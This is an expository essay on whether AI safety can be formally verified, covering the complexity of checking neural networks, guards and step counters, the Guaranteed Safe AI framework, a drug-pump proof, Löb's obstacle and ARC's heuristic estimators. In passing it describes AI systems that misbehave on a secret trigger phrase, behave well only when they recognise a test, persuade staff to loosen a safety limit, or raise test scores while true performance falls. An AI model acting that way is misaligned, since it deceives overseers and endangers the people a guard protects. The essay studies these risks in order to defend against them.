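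A system that never stops rewriting itself can still be provably safe. Suppose each new version adds 1 to every answer the previous version gave, and a system is safe if it always answers and never answers "10". A system that always answers "9" is safe now but unsafe after one rewrite. One that always answers "11" will go on to answer "12", "13" and so on, so we can easily prove that it will always be safe. The example is trivial, but it satisfies all the theorem's conditions. Similarly, a more capable AI could be free to rewrite everything except the guard on its actions.

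Gumbau Mezquita also argues that only another general AI could audit a general AI, and that the auditor would need its own auditor. But if the designers have to supply a proof, a short, simple program can check it, however complicated the AI is.

### One pass through a neural network

Each layer of a neural network computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives. Many networks then apply ReLU, the function max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A single pass through the network takes a fixed number of operations, so it always finishes.

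Whether a single pass through a ReLU network can produce a forbidden output is decidable, even if the inputs are real numbers. Each ReLU either passes its number on or outputs zero. Once we fix which ReLUs do which, the network is a linear function, and standard methods quickly find a bad input if there is one. But 300 ReLUs allow 2^300 combinations, about 2 × 10^90, which is too many to check one by one.

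The problem is to decide whether any input in a given region leads the network to an output in another region, where linear inequalities define both regions. *Reluplex* (2017) reported that this problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is both NP-hard and in NP. The opposite question, whether the network behaves well on every allowed input, is coNP-complete. The class coNP contains the questions for which a program can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is "no", which in this case is a single bad input.

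*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) gives a construction that shows why the problem is hard. For any logical formula, we can build an AI that takes truth values as input and misbehaves exactly when they make the formula false. The AI is perfectly safe if and only if the formula is always true, and checking that is coNP-complete. A ReLU network can implement this AI because, when x and y are 0 or 1, 1 − x gives "not x" and max(0, x + y − 1) gives "x and y".

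The original proof had gaps. One was that it didn't limit how many digits a bad input might need, so checking the input could take too long. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplied that limit. An earlier version, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with just one layer. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with at most four neurons in each layer.

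Other simple questions are just as hard. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that deciding whether a single ReLU layer always gives different outputs for different inputs is coNP-complete, even if each neuron uses at most two of the inputs.

All these results concern the worst case. If P differs from NP, no method is fast for every network, but a method may be fast for a particular one. *Reluplex* also describes a program that proved several properties of 300-ReLU networks designed to run on board aircraft.

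The problem becomes harder if inputs can have any length. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study a simplified form of the transformer, the design behind most language models, in which each attention step selects a single position in the text. Deciding whether such a model accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. For a model of size n, the shortest accepted input can have a length on the order of 2^(2^n). Real models, however, have a maximum input length. If the maximum is a million words, a bad input fits on a disk and can be confirmed as bad with one run of the model, so the problem is back in NP.

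### A network in a loop

Bournez and colleagues also show that a network with four neurons per layer can simulate any Turing machine if its output repeatedly becomes its next input. The network stores the machine's tape as a number in base 4, with the digit 1 for each 0 on the tape and 3 for each 1. For example, the tape 011 becomes 0.133 in base 4, which is 31/64. If the first symbol is 0, the number is between 1/4 and 1/2, and if it is 1, the number is between 3/4 and 1. The gap between these ranges lets a ReLU network read the symbol even though its output can't jump as its input changes.

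The difficulty of checking whether the loop can ever reach a forbidden region depends on how many passes it may make.

| Limit on the number of passes | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Written as a row of marks, one for each pass | NP-complete |
| Written in digits, so that 31 digits allow 10^30 passes | NEXP-complete |
| None | Undecidable |

The last result requires numbers with unlimited digits. If the network stores its four numbers in 32 bits each, it has at most 2^128 states between passes and must eventually repeat itself.

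A language model with a fixed maximum input length and fixed precision is also a finite system. Agarwal notes that Rice's theorem therefore doesn't apply to it, though the NP-hardness result does. But an AI agent's software calls the model repeatedly and lets it read and write files. With unlimited storage, the agent can run any program, because the model only has to carry out one step of a Turing machine per call, much as each person does in HCH. The email argument then applies to the agent.

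### Machines that always halt

Melo and colleagues want developers to prevent such loops from running forever. Their proposal has four parts.

1. Start with a finite set of components that provably have some desired property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it. For example, adding a layer to a network that always finishes gives another network that always finishes.
2. Filter the outputs through a judging program, as in the guarded AI. If a component never finishes, there is no output to judge.
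3. Count the steps of any outer loop. When the counter reaches its limit, force the system into a final state that no input can make it leave.
4. Keep the number of final states small, perhaps 32, so that human specialists can study each one.

They also suggest giving the AI a utility function that subtracts a growing penalty for time, so that after some point stopping is always better than continuing. This guarantees halting only if the AI maximises that function, which someone would also have to verify, whereas a step counter works whatever the AI is trying to do.

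Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting doesn't guarantee alignment, because a system can do harm and then stop. They claim that halting does make alignment decidable. This is true if inputs have a fixed length of L bits, since someone could in principle run the system on all 2^L of them, but not if inputs can have any length. Suppose an AI receives a number n, runs a fixed program p for n steps and sends a fraudulent email if p has stopped by then. This AI always halts, but deciding whether any input would make it send the email means deciding whether p halts. So Gumbau Mezquita is right that halting alone is not enough.

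Some properties of the parts also don't hold for the whole. Suppose a judge approves any order for up to one litre of a dangerous chemical. An agent in a loop could place a thousand such orders and have each one approved, so the judge has to take the agent's earlier actions into account. The step counter has the same problem. If users restart the agent every morning, the restarts create a loop again, and the proof has to cover what the agent can leave in its files.

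### Checkers that may answer "unknown" or make mistakes

Most of these results assume a checker that always answers and is never wrong. Relaxing either requirement has different effects on different problems.

| Problem | If the checker may answer "unknown" | If the checker may make mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Any program (Rice) | It can be completely reliable, but infinitely many safe programs remain unresolved | Flipping coins doesn't help, but a low error rate over random programs is possible |
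| All finite sizes (Trakhtenbrot) | It can confirm many requirements by finding proofs, and refute every false one by finding a counterexample | Flipping coins doesn't help |
| One pass through a network | Fast methods exist but are often inconclusive | Random tests find common failures and miss rare ones |
| A network in a loop with no limit on passes | As for any program | As for any program |

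The first entry follows from Post's result about semi-decidable questions. Suppose a reliable checker missed only finitely many safe programs. Adding a list of those programs to the checker would let it confirm every safe program. A second checker can confirm every unsafe program by running it on all inputs in parallel until it misbehaves. Safety would then be decidable, which it isn't.

For neural networks, one fast method calculates bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer. It never verifies a network that breaks the rule, but its bounds can be too loose. If x lies between 0 and 1 and two neurons both output x, their difference is always 0, but the method only establishes that it is between −1 and 1.

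Agarwal tested this method on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons, whose output was supposed to be at least 0.5 throughout a square region. The method certified boxes covering up to 49% of the square and was inconclusive from 64% upwards. The test doesn't show a fundamental barrier, although Agarwal presents it as evidence of one. The network was right at only 95% of the points on a test grid, so it may actually break the rule somewhere. An exact check would also have been easy, because 32 ReLUs divide the square into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each.

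Agarwal also argues that a fast checker can try only finitely many inputs and so can't rule out misbehaviour on the rest. The example is a system that outputs 1 whenever its input exceeds some threshold and is safe if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same outputs except on inputs between those values, so tests on other inputs can't tell them apart. But a checker that can read the system's code can look up the threshold. The argument limits what outside testing can establish and doesn't apply to proofs.

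Alfonseca and colleagues concede that practical checkers might manage with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". Whether this is possible depends on what the rate measures. If a checker flips coins and is right about every program with probability at least 2/3, a deterministic program can go through the possible coin flips until one verdict accounts for more than half of the probability. That program would always be right, which undecidability rules out, so the coin-flipping checker can't exist either.

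A halting checker can have a low error rate on *random* programs. If coin flips choose the program, as in the definition of Chaitin's constant, then for any ε > 0 there is a waiting time after which the program has at most an ε chance of halting. A checker that waits that long and answers "never halts" if the program is still running is wrong with probability at most ε. However, no program can calculate such a waiting time from ε, since that would make Chaitin's constant computable. The error bound also doesn't apply to an AI that a company has trained and wants to release, because coin flips didn't choose that program.

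Developers can also tolerate a small failure rate in the AI itself. Yao claims that verifying any sufficiently complex system remains intractable at a tolerance of one failure in a billion. But the theorem covers only tolerances below the smallest possible non-zero failure rate. If inputs have m bits and are all equally likely, that rate is 1/2^m. The theorem therefore applies to a tolerance of one in a billion only if m is below 30, and then a computer could try all the inputs, of which there are at most about half a billion. For larger m, about 4.6 billion random tests would have a 99% chance of exposing a system that fails more often than once in a billion.

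Yao also argues that average failure rates mean little for capable AI systems, because such systems actively search for unusual cases. Attackers do the same. Großmann adds that rare failures accumulate, so a failure rate of one in a billion means about one failure a day at a billion uses a day. Random tests would almost certainly miss a single secret phrase that makes an AI misbehave. A guard on the AI's actions would work whatever the phrase was, if it recognised the resulting action as harmful.

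## What has to be written down formally before a safety proof applies to the world?

We can prove that a guard blocks every action its rule forbids. Whether this protects anyone depends on what the rule forbids and on whether the program's commands have the effects its designers expect. Researchers who want to base AI safety on proofs therefore have to formally describe parts of the world as well as the program.

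### Two proposals and a change of plan

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that powerful hardware should run only programs that carry a machine-checkable proof that they meet a specification. Even the most intelligent AI can't prove a false theorem, and checking a proof takes little computation, so people could rely on a proof from an AI they don't trust. Tegmark and Omohundro call this approach the only path that guarantees safe control of artificial general intelligence. They expect AI to discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary code, because neural networks look too messy to verify. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which an automated tool extracted Python code from a network that had learned to add, and researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly.

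Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, divide what a guarantee needs into three parts.

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* shows that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. It may supply a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

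Each part has weaker and stronger versions. Specifications, for example, range from the intuitions of a panel of human judges, as in debate, to a complete formal account of everything people might want in any context.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this approach with £59 million through a programme that Dalrymple originally directed. The programme aimed to show that AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, its new director, Nora Ammann, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. A gatekeeper also does little good if people can use the same AI without one. ARIA had hoped that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available, but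 it now considers that hope disproved.

Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved too fast for specialised proving systems to be worth funding. ARIA moved £18 million to software tools for writing and checking proofs. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure.

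### A limit on a drug dose

Suppose an AI controls a pump that gives a hospital patient a painkiller. (The figures are invented.) At the start of each minute the AI requests a dose, and a small guard program adds it to the doses of the previous 59 minutes. If the total is at most 9.5 mg, the guard commands the pump to give the dose. Otherwise it commands no dose for that minute.

We can prove that, whatever the AI requests, the commands in any 60 consecutive minutes never add up to more than 9.5 mg. The total starts at zero. Each minute, either the guard has checked that the new total is within the limit, or it has added nothing, so the total can't have risen.

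So far this is a theorem about numbers that a program sends to a motor. We need three more steps to conclude anything about the patient.

1. Assume that the pump delivers at most 5% more than the guard commands. Then less than 10 mg enters the body in any hour.
2. Assume that the body clears at least 20% of the drug in it every hour, that the patient starts with none, and that no more arrives from elsewhere. If A(t) is the amount in the body after t hours, then A(t + 1) ≤ 0.8 × A(t) + 10. An amount of 50 mg or less therefore leads to at most 0.8 × 50 + 10 = 50 mg an hour later. Since the patient has at most 10 mg during the first hour, the amount never exceeds 50 mg.
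3. Assume that 50 mg is safe for this patient. Then the pump never causes an overdose.

| Statement | Status | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The guard commands at most 9.5 mg in 60 minutes | Theorem about the code | Nothing, but a hardware fault could stop the computer from following the code |
| The pump delivers at most 5% too much | Assumption about equipment | A worn part, or a bag with a stronger solution |
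| The body clears at least 20% an hour | Assumption about the body | Kidney failure |
| No drug arrives from elsewhere | Assumption about people | A nurse gives an extra injection |
| The body never holds more than 50 mg | Theorem, given the statements above | Any of their failures |
| 50 mg is safe | Assumption about harm | Another medicine that makes 30 mg dangerous |

The proof uses only an inequality, so it doesn't require a program that predicts the patient, and it would hold even if some process in the body were uncomputable. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour similarly. The world model gives a set of things a person might do, and the verifier checks the specification against each of them. But if the set includes a nurse injecting any amount by hand, no controller can pass. Whoever writes the model therefore has to exclude some behaviour and assume that people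 won't do it.

A sensor can replace one assumption with another. Suppose it measures the drug in the body to within 5 mg, and the guard allows a dose d only if

reading + 5 + 1.05 × d ≤ 50.

No dose from the pump can now take the patient above 50 mg, however slowly the body clears the drug. But if the sensor reads 20 mg too low, the amount could reach 65 mg. Engineers can test a sensor more easily than they can test every patient's kidneys, so relying on the sensor is probably better.

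### When the model may be wrong

One way to allow for error is to make the specification conservative, so that meeting it is sufficient but not necessary for safety. If some patients clear only 5% of the drug an hour, 10 mg an hour could build up to 200 mg, because 0.95 × 200 + 10 = 200. To keep every patient below 50 mg without a sensor, we would have to cut the hourly limit to 2.5 mg. That limit might leave most patients in pain, and even a pump that never delivers anything would satisfy the specification.

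Another way is to settle for a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it for n steps in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million per minute, this gives 99.6% for three days but only 59% for a year. We have to estimate ε from evidence, and to be 95% confident that it is below one in a million, we would need about three million minutes (5.7 years) of observation without a failure, in conditions like those the pump will meet later.

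Designers can also watch for signs that the model is wrong. If the drug level rises faster than the model allows, a monitor can hand control to a backup system. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that simply switching off the main controller may be dangerous, as in a moving car. The backup therefore needs its own specification, and its proof should rest on weaker assumptions than the main controller's.

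### From a dose limit to "does not harm people"

The dose limit concerns one quantity that people can measure in milligrams. A proof that a system never harms anyone would need formal definitions of "harm" and "cause", and a model of every way the system could affect people.

Harm is hard to define because it involves a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Ammann gives the example of limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. By that standard, a pump that withholds all painkillers does no harm, since the patient would have been in pain anyway. If we compare with the best available treatment instead, withholding the drug is harmful, but verification then requires knowing what the best treatment is. "Doing nothing" is also ambiguous once the pump is running, because it could mean leaving the dose unchanged or stopping it.

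The effects of a chatbot's advice are harder to model than those of a drug, because they depend on who follows it and in what circumstances. Dalrymple and colleagues consider forbidding only advice that the AI believes is harmful, but a verifier would then need a reliable way to find out what the AI believes.

Designers often use a measurable substitute for harm, such as the number of complaints from patients. Patients who complain less are usually in less pain, but an AI that minimises complaints might keep its patients too sedated to speak. The better the AI is at planning, the more closely the measure has to match what people mean by harm.

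Choosing how long a period the specification should cover is another difficulty. Approving a system for one year and then verifying it again makes the proof easier, but a specification that covers only that year would allow a drug that causes cancer 20 years later.

### Objections about bodies and values

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that researchers won't obtain strong guarantees about physical systems any time soon. One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the rover's software, but the proof didn't cover the physics of landing or even a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

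Dickson also considers a machine that makes DNA and comes with a proof that its products are harmless. The proof would seem to require simulating a virus in a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

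A commenter under Dickson's essay calls the objection a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues give the narrower example of a machine that can't make *certain* pathogens. Verifying a program that checks each request against a list of pathogens doesn't require simulating a body. But such a machine would still make a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list. Dickson's objection does apply to Tegmark and Omohundro's call for proofs that biochemical designs are safe for humans, and to another example from Dalrymple and colleagues, which covers any substance that could damage health.

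Restricted proofs can still be valuable. Ammann cites a US defence programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. However, attackers have broken into other verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of the hardware. Dickson adds that a proof about a design doesn't show that the actual machine matches it. Ammann accepts this and lists it among the programme's open problems.

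*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a safety proof could become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. This worry matters less than Dickson's points, because current physics is extremely reliable in ordinary conditions and a specification can require the system to stay within them. For example, discovering a theory of quantum gravity wouldn't change the inequality for the pump.

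*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) raises three objections to formal accounts of values. First, facts about what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose. Second, values such as liberty and equality have no common scale, so no utility function can represent them completely. Third, an AI's effects on the world can change what a concept needs to cover. For example, a system that must obtain users' consent might cultivate so much trust that users agree to things they would otherwise have refused.

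Spizzirri objects to any method that aims to align an AI by having it optimise a formal representation of values. A safety limit has to specify less. The hospital can choose the 50 mg limit without inferring it from anyone's behaviour, and people who disagree about how to weigh comfort against alertness can still agree that 200 mg is too much. But the objection about changing concepts applies to limits too. Suppose staff may raise the limit, and the AI persuades a trusting nurse to do so. The patient then receives an overdose with the staff's consent, even though the guard enforces the new limit and its proof remains valid.

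Spizzirri objects that regularly updating the specification produces "a moving trap". That may be true, but the argument doesn't show that the revisions must always come too late. Spizzirri also accepts that specification-based methods have great practical value and argues only that they can't solve alignment by themselves.

### When AI writes the proofs

Producing the proofs used to take the most work. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, AI systems could prove 56.5% of the theorems in one standard library in 2020 and 82.6% in 2022. By late 2026, AI systems were solving mathematical problems that people had failed to solve, and producing long machine-checked proofs of the results. In a reply to Dickson, Omohundro agrees with most of the specific criticisms but expects the usefulness of formal methods to change as AI gets better at mathematics and adversaries become more powerful.

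Ammann writes that as verification scales up, specifications and assumptions become the parts that people need to understand and audit carefully. A proof checker can't detect a false assumption about the world. Suppose someone adds two rules to the model of the pump: it always delivers at least 1 mg an hour, and it delivers nothing while its battery is flat. If the model also allows the battery to be flat for an hour, it contradicts itself. Anything follows from a contradiction, so an AI could prove that the patient never receives an overdose, and the checker would accept the proof.

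AI can help to find such contradictions, suggest missing cases and show where two proposed specifications differ. It can't settle by proof whether 50 mg is safe or how much pain justifies a small risk. In pure mathematics, experts usually agree on what a statement means before anyone proves it. A specification for a login system falls between these two cases. "Nobody gets in without valid credentials" is easy to formalise, but a system that admits a thief with a stolen password still satisfies it.

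### Approving a successor

An AI that improves itself must decide whether to trust its next version, and here the logic of proof causes a problem that better models can't remove. Let S be a consistent formal system, with axioms and rules that a program can check, that is strong enough for basic arithmetic. Write Prov(A) for the arithmetical statement that S proves A. *Löb's theorem* then applies:

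If S proves "if Prov(A), then A", then S proves A.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence L, which means "if Prov(L), then A".

1. If S proves L, then S proves "if Prov(L), then A", because that is what L means.
2. If S proves L, it can also check that proof, so it proves Prov(L). Combining this with step 1, S proves A.
3. S can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if Prov(L), then Prov(A)".
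4. By assumption, S proves "if Prov(A), then A". It therefore proves "if Prov(L), then A".
5. That statement is L. So S proves L and, by step 2, it proves A.

If S could prove its own reliability in general, it would prove "if Prov(A), then A" for every statement A. It would then prove every A, including 0 = 1, and would be inconsistent.

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff applied this to self-improvement in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They consider an AI that takes an action only after proving in S that the action is safe. The AI is deciding whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can prove that if the successor takes an action b, then Prov(b is safe). To approve the successor, it has to conclude that b is safe without knowing what b will be. But S can prove "if Prov(b is safe), then b is safe" only for actions it can already prove safe. The AI therefore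 can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

The AI could approve a successor that uses a weaker system whose reliability S can prove. But that successor would have to choose a still weaker system for its own successor. If the designers started with a tower of 100 systems, the AI would run out of systems after 99 upgrades.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) considers letting the AI act on Prov(A), the statement that A is provable in its formal system S, as well as on A. This handles simple cases, but the AI might prove that S proves A(n) for each number n and still be unable to prove "A(n) holds for every n". Weaver instead adds a notion of *assertible* statements. The rules allow the system to infer "A is assertible" from A, but not the reverse. The enlarged system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible.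 Weaver shows that, if the original axioms are true, it never proves a false arithmetical statement or proves that one is assertible. An AI could therefore act on whatever is assertible. The system still can't infer that an assertible statement is true, so the designers make that inference when they permit the AI to act on it.

Other proposals change the kind of reasoning. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief run into the same obstacle and offers two that avoid it. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties from one version to the next.

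The obstacle matters only if the successor's safety depends on its later proofs having true conclusions. The pump's AI can approve any successor that doesn't tamper with the guard, because the proof about the guard covers every possible request.

Successors should also work well, and no test can fully ensure this either. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) uses an argument close to Rice's theorem to show that no program can accept exactly those updates that are improvements. It also proves that no program can reliably find even one improvement in a stream of proposals that contains one. Both tasks become possible if the program judges each update by a fixed-length test and considers only finitely many proposals.

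But Moser and colleagues also construct a chain of updates in which the test score rises every time while the true score falls. For example, each update to the pump's AI might gain one point in a 24-hour test and lose two points afterwards. Ten such updates would raise the test score by ten points and lower the true score, which covers both periods, by ten.

### Estimates in place of proofs

Even with a correct specification, people may be unable to find a proof that a large neural network satisfies it. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) look for a formal kind of argument that gives an estimate instead of a proof. A *heuristic estimator* takes a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about it, and revises its estimate as the list grows. It treats two things as independent until an argument shows a connection between them.

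Mathematicians already reason this way about primes, estimating how often n and n + 2 are both prime without needing a proof that infinitely many such pairs exist. Near one million, about 7.2% of whole numbers are prime. If n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime about 0.52% of the time. But if n is an odd prime, n + 2 is odd too, which doubles the estimate to 1.05%. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers it to 0.79%, and continuing with 5, 7 and so on brings it to about 0.69%.

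The same method applies to safety. If two sensors in the pump each fail once in 1,000 days, we would first estimate that both fail on the same day once in a million days. If someone points out that the sensors share a power supply that fails once in 10,000 days, the estimate rises to about once in 10,000 days. Unlike a valid proof, an estimate might need this kind of correction.

This approach depends on every striking pattern having a reason. In 2025, Eric Neyman stated one version of this idea as a precise conjecture. It concerns reversible circuits that turn 3n bits into 3n bits, and the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and in a random circuit each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also does. We would expect about 1,024 such cases, and the chance of none is roughly 10^−445.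 According to the conjecture, there is a fast checker that accepts every circuit with this property if given a suitable short hint, and that rejects at least 99% of random circuits whatever the hint. The hint may fall short of a proof, because the checker may also accept some circuits that lack the property.

Christiano and Neyman developed these ideas at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which hopes to estimate how often an AI will cause a catastrophe without waiting to observe one. ARC's estimates must never rely on the assumption that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. ARC illustrates this with the question of whether numbers below 2^30 have an even or odd number of prime factors. If we tested 1,000 of them and found that 520 had an even number and 480 an odd number, we would ordinarily estimate that even counts lead by 4% overall. Under ARC's approach, we would presume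 that the remaining numbers are evenly split, so the estimated lead would be only 40 out of about a billion. This caution is useful for an AI that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

ARC conjectures that for any type of network, some method of this kind does at least as well as sampling, on average over random weights. It has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple type of network more efficiently than sampling does. But training gives networks structure that random ones lack, and ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of using that structure.

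Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, gives the organization about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano considers it very likely that neural networks' behaviour has explanations, but less likely than not that people can feasibly find them. If the approach fails, Christiano thinks there is a good chance of learning this within 6 to 12 months.

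ARC's plan requires a mathematical function that scores an AI's outputs or their consequences, because even a perfect estimator needs something to estimate. The function may be far too slow to run. One candidate is the user's later judgement, but the AI might try to influence that. The researcher who wrote ARC's overview calls defining this function the most neglected part of ARC's work.
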